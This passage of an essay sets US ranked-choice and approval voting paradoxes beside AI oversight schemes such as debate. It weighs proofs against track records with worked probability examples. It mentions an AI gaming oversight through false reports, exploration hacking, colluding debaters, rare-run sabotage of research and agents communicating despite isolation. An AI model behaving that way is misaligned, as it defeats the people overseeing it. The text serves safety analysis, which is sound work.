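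If 2,582 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had put Begich first, he would have won. He would also have won if 5,164 of them had not voted, because Palin would have come last and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,695 to 79,451. Peltola could also have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won.

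A different rule might not have changed the result. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used the ballots and some assumptions about voters to estimate the outcome under other rules. Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, but Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff.

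Alaskans voted on the same three candidates again in November, along with a fourth who received less than 2% of the vote. Palin's supporters now knew from real ballots that she had lost to Peltola and that Begich might have won. Yet she again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of him. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as a sign that few people vote strategically even with excellent information. Compromising on Begich would not have worked anyway, because Peltola had gained enough support to beat either Republican head to head.

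### How often the paradoxes occur

Graham-Squire and McCune also searched 182 American ranked-choice elections in which nobody won a majority of first choices.

| Problem | Share of elections |
| --- | --- |
| The Condorcet winner lost | 1.1% |
| Removing a losing candidate would have changed the winner | 1.6% |
| More support would have made the winner lose | 1.6% |
| Less support would have made a loser win | 1.1% |
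| Some voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates or not voting | 0.5% |
| Some voters would have done better by putting a compromise candidate first | 3.8% |
| The winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast | 52% |

Only eight of the elections had any of the first six problems. The search may have missed a few cases, because no known test finds every paradox of this kind. But most of these problems can't arise when a candidate wins a majority of first choices. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found such a winner in 228 of 421 American ranked-choice elections.

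In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined a larger set of 538 American elections, including 28 for offices in the American Psychological Association. All but two had a Condorcet winner, as did 1,056 of the 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they studied. They discuss two elections, in Burlington and Alaska, in which ranked-choice voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner.

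Todd and Volić also looked at 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found very different results, with 26% having no Condorcet winner. The polls with one averaged nine options and 33 ballots, so ties and near-ties were much more likely than in a city election. A developer who asks a small panel of AI judges to rank many answers should probably expect results more like those of the online polls.

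Many of the elections behind the low rates also had only one or two strong candidates. The Burlington and Alaska elections each had three, and a designer who expects close three-way contests should expect more failures. Voters have few chances to practise producing a paradox, but an AI system that plays the same oversight game thousands of times in training could learn to create the rare conditions in which a false report benefits it.

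### How many voters vote strategically

Ballots show when a false ranking would have helped a voter, but not how many rankings were false. Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, investigated this with a survey of 2,347 Americans in the six days up to the 2016 presidential election. The Center for Election Science designed the survey, and the center's director was one of the researchers.

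About half the respondents saw a list of four candidates, including Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The others saw nine, including Bernie Sanders, who had lost the Democratic nomination to Clinton. Everyone voted under four rules and also scored from 0 to 5 how much they wanted each candidate to win, regardless of the candidate's chances.

| Rule | Winner among four | Winner among nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
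| One vote per person | Clinton | Clinton |
| Ranked-choice voting, up to three ranks | Clinton | Clinton |
| Approval voting | Clinton | Clinton 39.8%, Sanders 39.3%, a statistical tie |
| Scores from 0 to 5 | Clinton | Sanders |

Few people voted against their honest scores. With nine candidates, 5.2% gave their single vote to someone they had not scored highest, and 4.4% ranked such a candidate first. Among those who honestly preferred Sanders to Clinton, 3.8% gave Clinton their single vote.

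There were more departures under a stricter test. With ranked-choice voting, 24.7% of respondents did not list their three favourites in order, but most of these cases involved minor candidates. Only 4.3% made what looked like a simple strategic move in the contest between Clinton and Trump. Another 2.0% ranked whichever of the two they disliked, apparently because they thought their opposition would not count unless they did.

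Sanders lost to Clinton under ranked-choice voting, and Igersheim and colleagues found that he would still have lost if everyone had voted according to their honest scores. By those scores, 54% of people with a preference between the two favoured him. Like Montroll and Begich, he had broad support but too few first choices. For a designer, how a rule counts honest reports may therefore matter more than the dishonest reports it permits.

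The survey may also help explain why some voters in Fargo and St. Louis approved only one candidate. Nearly three-quarters of respondents approved only one candidate when given four, and about half did when given nine. In similar French experiments, the share never exceeded 25%. French voters usually have several serious candidates in the first round of presidential elections, so the difference may mean that Americans mark one name partly out of habit.

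The respondents cast votes that had no consequences, and they may have tried to make those votes match their scores. A real campaign under another rule would also have involved different tactics and perhaps different candidates. Still, the rates are low compared with the 23% of medical students who misreported in the residency experiment, where honesty was provably the best strategy. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that strategy-proofness is a poor guide to how many people will be honest.

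The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not show how often a false ballot would help the voter who casts it. That depends on the candidates, how close the contest is and what voters know, so researchers have to study real elections.

### Repeal, distrust and complexity

Burlington repealed ranked-choice voting after the 2009 election, so one rare failure may have been enough to end the reform. Alaska had a similar failure in its first ranked-choice election but kept the system. A repeal measure failed by 743 votes in 2024, and voters rejected another in November 2026 by 53.5% to 46.5% in an unofficial count (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). The 2026 measure would also have restored party primaries and repealed rules on disclosing campaign donors, so the vote was not only about how Alaska counts ballots.

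Many of the complaints had little to do with paradoxes. After losing in August 2022, Palin called the system "convoluted" and "confusing". In 2026, critics objected that little-known candidates could reach the final ballot. The Senate race included two Republicans named Dan Sullivan, the sitting senator and a retired teacher. Percival cites a New York Times investigation that found that operatives aligned with Peltola, the Democratic candidate, had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola denied knowing about this or taking part in it, and the teacher denied that his candidacy was illegitimate.

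Theorems about voters who misreport their preferences assume a fixed list of candidates, so they don't cover attempts to influence an election by adding a name. If someone adds a teacher to the ballot to draw votes from a senator, ranked ballots may limit the damage, because a confused voter who ranks the teacher first and the senator second could still help the senator.

North Dakota's legislature passed a law that bans approval voting and ranked-choice voting in every local, state and federal election and overrides city ordinances. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it on April 15, 2025. Nowhere in the state used ranked-choice voting, so that part of the ban can't have been a response to a local failure. The law also ended approval voting in Fargo, where voters had adopted it by a wide margin and used it from 2020 to 2024. Fargo elected a new mayor in June 2026, as Nelson reports in *June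 9 City of Fargo election results are certified* (2026), more than a year after Armstrong signed the ban.

As of March 2026, St. Louis was the only American city using approval voting, according to Ballotpedia. The Forward Party, a small party in Utah, used it in December 2025 to choose a replacement for a state senator. Its 1,324 voters marked an average of 1.7 candidates each.

Ranked-choice voting is somewhat harder for voters to understand and use than voting for a single candidate. In the research collected in New America's *The Voting Experience*, 86% of San Francisco voters surveyed at polling places in 2004 said they understood the new system fairly well or perfectly. But in a comparison of cities, 61% of voters in ranked-choice cities found the voting instructions very easy to understand, versus 73% in cities where people cast a single vote. Most studies found no increase in the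 share of votes that didn't count. But in Minneapolis, the share of voters who spoiled a ballot and had to ask for another rose from 1% in 2005, before the change, to 4% in 2013.

Reformers can also damage trust by promising too much. FairVote says that the count continues until one candidate has more than half of the vote, but this is true only of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. In 95 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, the winner had less than half of all ballots cast, and in a 2010 San Francisco race the winner had 24.3%. Some cities make this more likely by limiting how many candidates a voter may rank. The winner fell short of half in 57 of the 72 elections where the limit prevented a complete ranking, compared with 38 of the other 110.

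The theorems about voting rules all leave out the possibility that a legislature will ban the rule or that the public will lose patience with it. AI developers can abandon an oversight scheme more easily than a city can change its elections, and they may do so because the scheme is slow, costly or hard to explain, even if its proof is correct.

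## How to combine a proof with a track record

A developer may have to choose between an oversight scheme with a proof and another with good test results. The developer then has to judge how likely the proof's assumptions are to fail, and how likely the tested scheme is to behave differently on the work the developer cares about, because either problem would remove most of the value of the evidence for that scheme.

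### The case for relying on proofs

Researchers can measure a scheme's accuracy only on tasks whose answers they know, but they want to use it on tasks whose answers nobody can check. A judge who is right 95% of the time about competition mathematics may be easy to mislead about a research plan, and testing the judge on more mathematics problems won't reveal this. On tasks without known answers, researchers can look only for biases they already know about.

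Tests also cover only the strategies that somebody tried. If a scheme makes no mistakes in 300 tests, and those tests are a random sample of future cases, a developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But an AI that looks for the judge's weaknesses will not produce a random sample. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that testing can never assure safety, because safety is a claim about everything a system might do. Testing can only refute such a claim, which takes one bad run. A proof can establish it under four conditions, including that whatever checks the proof is sound and that the mathematical definition of safety captures what people mean by the word.

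*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory behind debate, gives an example of a flaw that tests could easily miss. Robert Moses never held elected office in New York, but he drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without noticing. An AI that drafts laws could do the same. Expert lawyers would have to read every draft used in training in full to catch this by ordinary checking. In a debate, an opponent with equal legal skill would have a reason to point out the phrase.

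### What cryptographers do

In the same post, Jonah Brown-Cohen hopes that debate protocols can do for AI training what cryptographic protocols do for computer security. Designers would have provable guarantees under clear assumptions, and the mathematical model would match how the systems behave in practice.

A typical cryptographic proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard, such as factoring a very large number. If the problem is that hard, the proof covers every attack of the kind it defines, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers can then concentrate on that one problem.

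Sometimes the problem a proof relies on turns out to be easier than expected. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography used online. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the flaws do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether a proof covered them. But if a proof relied on the hardness of a problem that is now easier, the proof is still correct but no longer guarantees security.

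Cryptographers therefore don't rely on proofs alone. Anthropic and OpenAI write in their statement that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to change after new discoveries. She received a Turing Award for work on the theory of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

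Scrutiny can find a problem before anyone depends on the scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production system. An assumption can also weaken gradually. According to Goldwasser, a quantum attack that Anthropic published on November 30 would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. Designers can often respond to such a result by choosing larger keys.

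The comparison with encryption supports using proofs to identify a few assumptions that many people then try to break. Debate is still some way from meeting this standard. Factoring a given number is equally hard whoever uses the encryption, but the reliability of judging varies with the judge, the topic and the debaters, so a developer has to test it again for each new model.

Failures are also harder to notice in debate than in cryptography. As the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, which recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. When a debater fools the judge, the wrong verdict looks like any other. Green adds that even a computer-checked proof still needs experts, because the result depends heavily on how the theorem is stated.

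A debate theorem can also treat a procedure as efficient when no one could carry it out. Brown-Cohen notes that an AI may solve a problem using shortcuts that people can't judge, and that the version people can judge may be much longer. If the number of steps is squared, a 10,000-step calculation becomes 100 million steps long. Both lengths count as polynomial, but a debater may be unable to write out the longer one.

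### The case for relying on track records

Software engineers have direct evidence of where proofs stop protecting people. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that their designers had proved correct, using a computer to check the proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced incorrect results. According to their explanation, quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specifications, auxiliary tools, and the code connecting the verified parts to everything else. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of looking.

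The proofs established what they were meant to, which is a good reason to value them. But knowing that a protocol is correct does not help users whose server has crashed. A similar gap can appear when an AI agent handles money. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a provable spending limit. Even if a payment is recorded as within budget, the service may still have charged additional fees.

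A designer who compares a theorem's assumptions with the facts will still miss whatever the model leaves out. Rothkopf's builder lost money in negotiations after the auction, and Klemperer's Dutch and Swiss sales failed because too few firms chose to bid. Developers can also be mistaken about their own systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

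Tests of a complete scheme can reveal such problems even if nobody has thought of them, because they measure the errors that occur, whatever their cause. This is the best reason to prefer a scheme with a track record to one with only a proof. The weakness of a track record is that nobody may know why the scheme worked, as with the early hospital match.

### What the debate safety case rests on

Buhl and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in their safety case for an AI research agent. It was the first detailed sketch of its kind to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence, but much of the argument still depends on experiments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, where the researchers work, posted a version that lists the evidence for each claim:

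| Claim | Support from theory | Support from tests or expert judgment | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training has come close to an equilibrium | A proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play one | Signs that further training brings little improvement | Evidence that training can find it, and that the debaters have not held back good moves |
| At equilibrium, the system is mostly right | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Trial debates that measure judges' errors | Evidence that small errors don't change the answers |
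| It stays mostly right in use | An argument that continued training keeps the same incentives | Checks that the developer retrains it often enough | A method for settings where a few errors could be disastrous |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | A calculation of how many harmful actions are likely | Expert analysis of how the agent could sabotage research | A way to rule out subtle sabotage over a long period |

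The proof for the second claim connects debate to a hypothetical procedure in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. It does not show that this procedure finds the truth. For example, a debater might use "safe" to mean "passed the tests" in one sub-claim and "cannot cause harm" in another. Judges who each see only one sub-claim would not notice the change in meaning, however many judges there were.

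Exploration hacking is when a model avoids trying moves that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that it is mostly a hunch that this is the main reason training might settle in the wrong place, and they leave the space for evidence blank. They also leave it blank for stability. One of their proposed tests for exploration hacking is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

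The calculation in the fourth claim depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are harmful, and sabotage takes 30 harmful actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 in one run is less than one in a million. But if the agent behaves perfectly in 99% of runs and harmfully throughout the rest, the average error rate is still 1%, and the agent can sabotage one run in a hundred. A theorem that limits only the average error rate allows both cases. Buhl and colleagues reduce the danger by training throughout deployment and resetting the datacentre between runs, so the argument also depends on the reset working.

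*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI developers tend to use one to justify a finished system. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to some others, because the sketch begins by restricting what the agent can do. But a developer who waited until just before deployment to fill in the table would find the gaps too late to change the training.

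Researchers disagree about how much a new proof should change the overall assessment of an oversight mechanism. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She was more enthusiastic about experiments, alone or combined with theory, than about pure theory. She also wanted a high standard for success, with well-trained judges who study the arguments closely reaching the right answer very reliably. An improvement in judges' accuracy from 60% to 66% could be statistically significant in a large experiment, but their verdicts would still be too unreliable to depend on safely.

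Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety case, thought the theorem should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. He also expects models trained on checkable tasks to behave usefully on tasks that are harder to check, so he sees the practical question as how much debate improves reliability for the resources it takes.

Pfau suggested testing debate on questions that require judgment but have known answers. Debaters would argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they could see the book. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the judge would have to consider which proof an author would naturally choose. Success on such questions would be better evidence that debate works for research advice than success on arithmetic, though still incomplete.

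### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer is choosing between two oversight schemes that cost the same and reject equally few correct answers. Scheme A has a proof, and it approves 1% of wrong answers if the proof's assumptions hold and 30% if they don't. Scheme B has no proof, but in tests it approved 8% of wrong answers.

Let p be the probability that A's assumptions hold. Its expected error rate, in percent, is

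1 × p + 30 × (1 − p) = 30 − 29p.

This is below 8 when p is greater than 22/29, or about 0.76. A developer who is 90% sure of the assumptions should choose A, and one who is 60% sure should choose B.

B's test results may not carry over to real work either. Suppose they do with probability 0.9, and that B approves 30% of wrong answers too if they don't. Its expected error rate is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 10.2%, and the threshold for choosing A falls to 19.8/29, or about 0.68. Doubting that tests on checkable tasks carry over is therefore a reason to accept a less certain proof.

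It is easy to overestimate p because it is the probability that all of A's assumptions hold together. If a theorem needs four independent assumptions and each is 93% likely, the probability that all four hold is about 0.75, just below the first threshold.

Engineers have used a similar idea for software. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) reviews Bev Littlewood's proposal to give a program a probability of being perfect. A proof raises that probability, but not to 1, because verification can itself go wrong. The developer in the example needs an equivalent probability for an oversight scheme. No formula gives it, but writing down even a rough estimate would show the developer whether the choice depends on it.

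### Rare disasters and shared failures

The same sum gives a more dramatic result when a proof or calculation makes a disaster look extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write it as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where X is the disaster and A now means that the argument for safety is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the true risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even an argument that the disaster is impossible would leave about the same risk.

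Ord and colleagues separate mistakes in the calculation from inadequate models and inadequate theories. They cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, so people make arithmetical mistakes even when lives are at stake. Computer-checked proofs can remove most calculation mistakes, but they do much less about inadequate models, which have caused most of the failures of auction and debate theorems.

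Disasters also change which scheme is better, because the two may fail in different ways. Count each approved wrong answer as a cost of 1. Now suppose that a scheme which fails also gives the AI a 1 in 1,000 chance, for every hundred wrong answers, of causing a disaster as costly as 50,000 ordinary errors. This adds an expected cost of 50 per hundred wrong answers. If B's record carries over with probability 0.9, the thresholds are:

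| Which scheme's failure can cause a disaster | A is better if its assumptions hold with probability above |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.68 |
| Only A's | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.82 |
| Only B's | 0.51 |

How a scheme fails can matter as much as how often it fails. In prover-estimator debate, a lack of stable arguments mainly makes the scheme less useful, but an untrustworthy judge may approve false answers. A developer should therefore demand stronger evidence that the judge is trustworthy than that stable arguments exist.

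A developer who can afford both schemes can use them together and accept an answer only when both approve it. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies safety systems of this type, which pair a complex, tested component with one simple enough that it may be perfect. Suppose the tested component fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect simple component would fail whenever the tested one does, both fail together on at most 1 demand in 100,000 on average. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) adds that an assessor's beliefs about the two components may not be independent. For instance, an assessor who discovers that a company tests carelessly should become more doubtful about both.

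Correlation does not affect a choice between A alone and B alone, because the expected error of each depends only on its own chances of failure. It matters a great deal when the developer uses both. Suppose A's assumptions hold with probability 0.8 and B's record carries over with probability 0.9:

| Scheme | Wrong answers approved |
| --- | --- |
| B alone | 10.2% |
| A alone | 6.8% |
| Both, with independent failures | 0.7% |
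| Both, if B fails only when A does | 1.2% |
| Both, if they also approve the same wrong answers when both fail | 3.3% |

Using both schemes is still the best option in this example, but a shared weakness makes the combination almost five times less effective. If both schemes use the same AI judge, one persuasive trick may defeat both. Requiring two approvals would also make the developer reject more correct answers.

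Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, and once in ten when their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including debate, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. A developer who already relies on human ratings may therefore gain more from adding a mediocre safeguard that does not depend on human judgment than from adding a better one that does.

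### Testing the assumptions one at a time

The break-even calculation needs a probability that A's assumptions hold and an error rate for when they don't. A developer can improve both estimates by listing the assumptions, testing each one separately, and measuring how fast performance falls when it doesn't hold. Economists face a similar problem when they use AI to measure things they can't check directly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) advises them to state each assumption, defend it for the case at hand, evaluate it where evidence exists, and report how the conclusions change as they relax it.

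The list should include what the theorem takes for granted as well as what it states. For a debate protocol, it might begin like this:

| Assumption | How to break it deliberately |
| --- | --- |
| The judge's verdicts are correct | Reverse a known share of verdicts, first at random and then on the questions where a dishonest debater would gain most |
| The debaters have similar knowledge | Give one debater a stronger model or extra documents, and widen the gap in steps |
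| Each debater wants to win | Train both copies to share another aim, and see whether they take turns losing |
| Training finds good replies | Stop training Alice, and train Bob against her for longer |
| True answers have arguments that survive small errors | Use questions whose best arguments depend on more and more steps being right |

Elasky and colleagues' comparison of critics with judges is another test of this kind, since it checks one condition on problems with known answers. Changing one thing at a time lets the developer see what caused a drop in accuracy. Breaking assumptions in pairs is a useful next step, because a slightly unreliable judge and a slightly weaker opponent may do much more harm together than separately.

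A theorem sometimes predicts how quickly performance should fall. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, where honesty is a dominant strategy, the number of runs needed to catch a lie grows with the argument's sensitivity, ρ. With three levels, a 95% chance of detection takes 23 runs if ρ is 2, 191 if it is 4, and 1,533 if it is 8. Each doubling of ρ multiplies the number of runs by about eight, so a developer who measures ρ on typical arguments can tell in advance whether the protocol is practical.

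Errors by the judge have a more abrupt effect. Suppose ρ is 4, the developer rejects an answer after a single loss, and the judge sometimes rejects a true claim at random. An honest Alice then survives all 191 runs this often:

| Judge's error rate | Chance that an honest Alice survives |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 3% | 0.3% |

The protocol still works reasonably well at 0.1%, but at 1% it is almost useless in this form. Knowing that judges are usually right is not enough, so the developer should measure how often the judge is wrong before spending money on training.

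The break-even calculation can show which test to run first. Suppose a developer thinks A's assumptions hold with probability 0.7, when the threshold is 0.76. A test of the most doubtful assumption would pass 95% of the time if they hold and 40% of the time if they don't. Passing would raise the probability to

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.85,

and failing would lower it to 0.16. A pass would change the choice from B to A, so the test is worth a good deal. If the developer had started at 0.98, even a failure would leave the probability at 0.80, and the developer would choose A whatever happened.

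The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results, and should allow for the chance that the proof relies on assumptions nobody listed. The best way to find those assumptions is to test the whole scheme by rewarding people or AI systems for getting a false answer approved by any means. The developer should add any new weakness to the list, along with a test for it.

Some assumptions will fail only after deployment, for instance when a new model knows more than the one that checks it. For each assumption, the developer therefore needs a measurement that would reveal the failure, a person responsible for watching it, and a safer procedure to return to.
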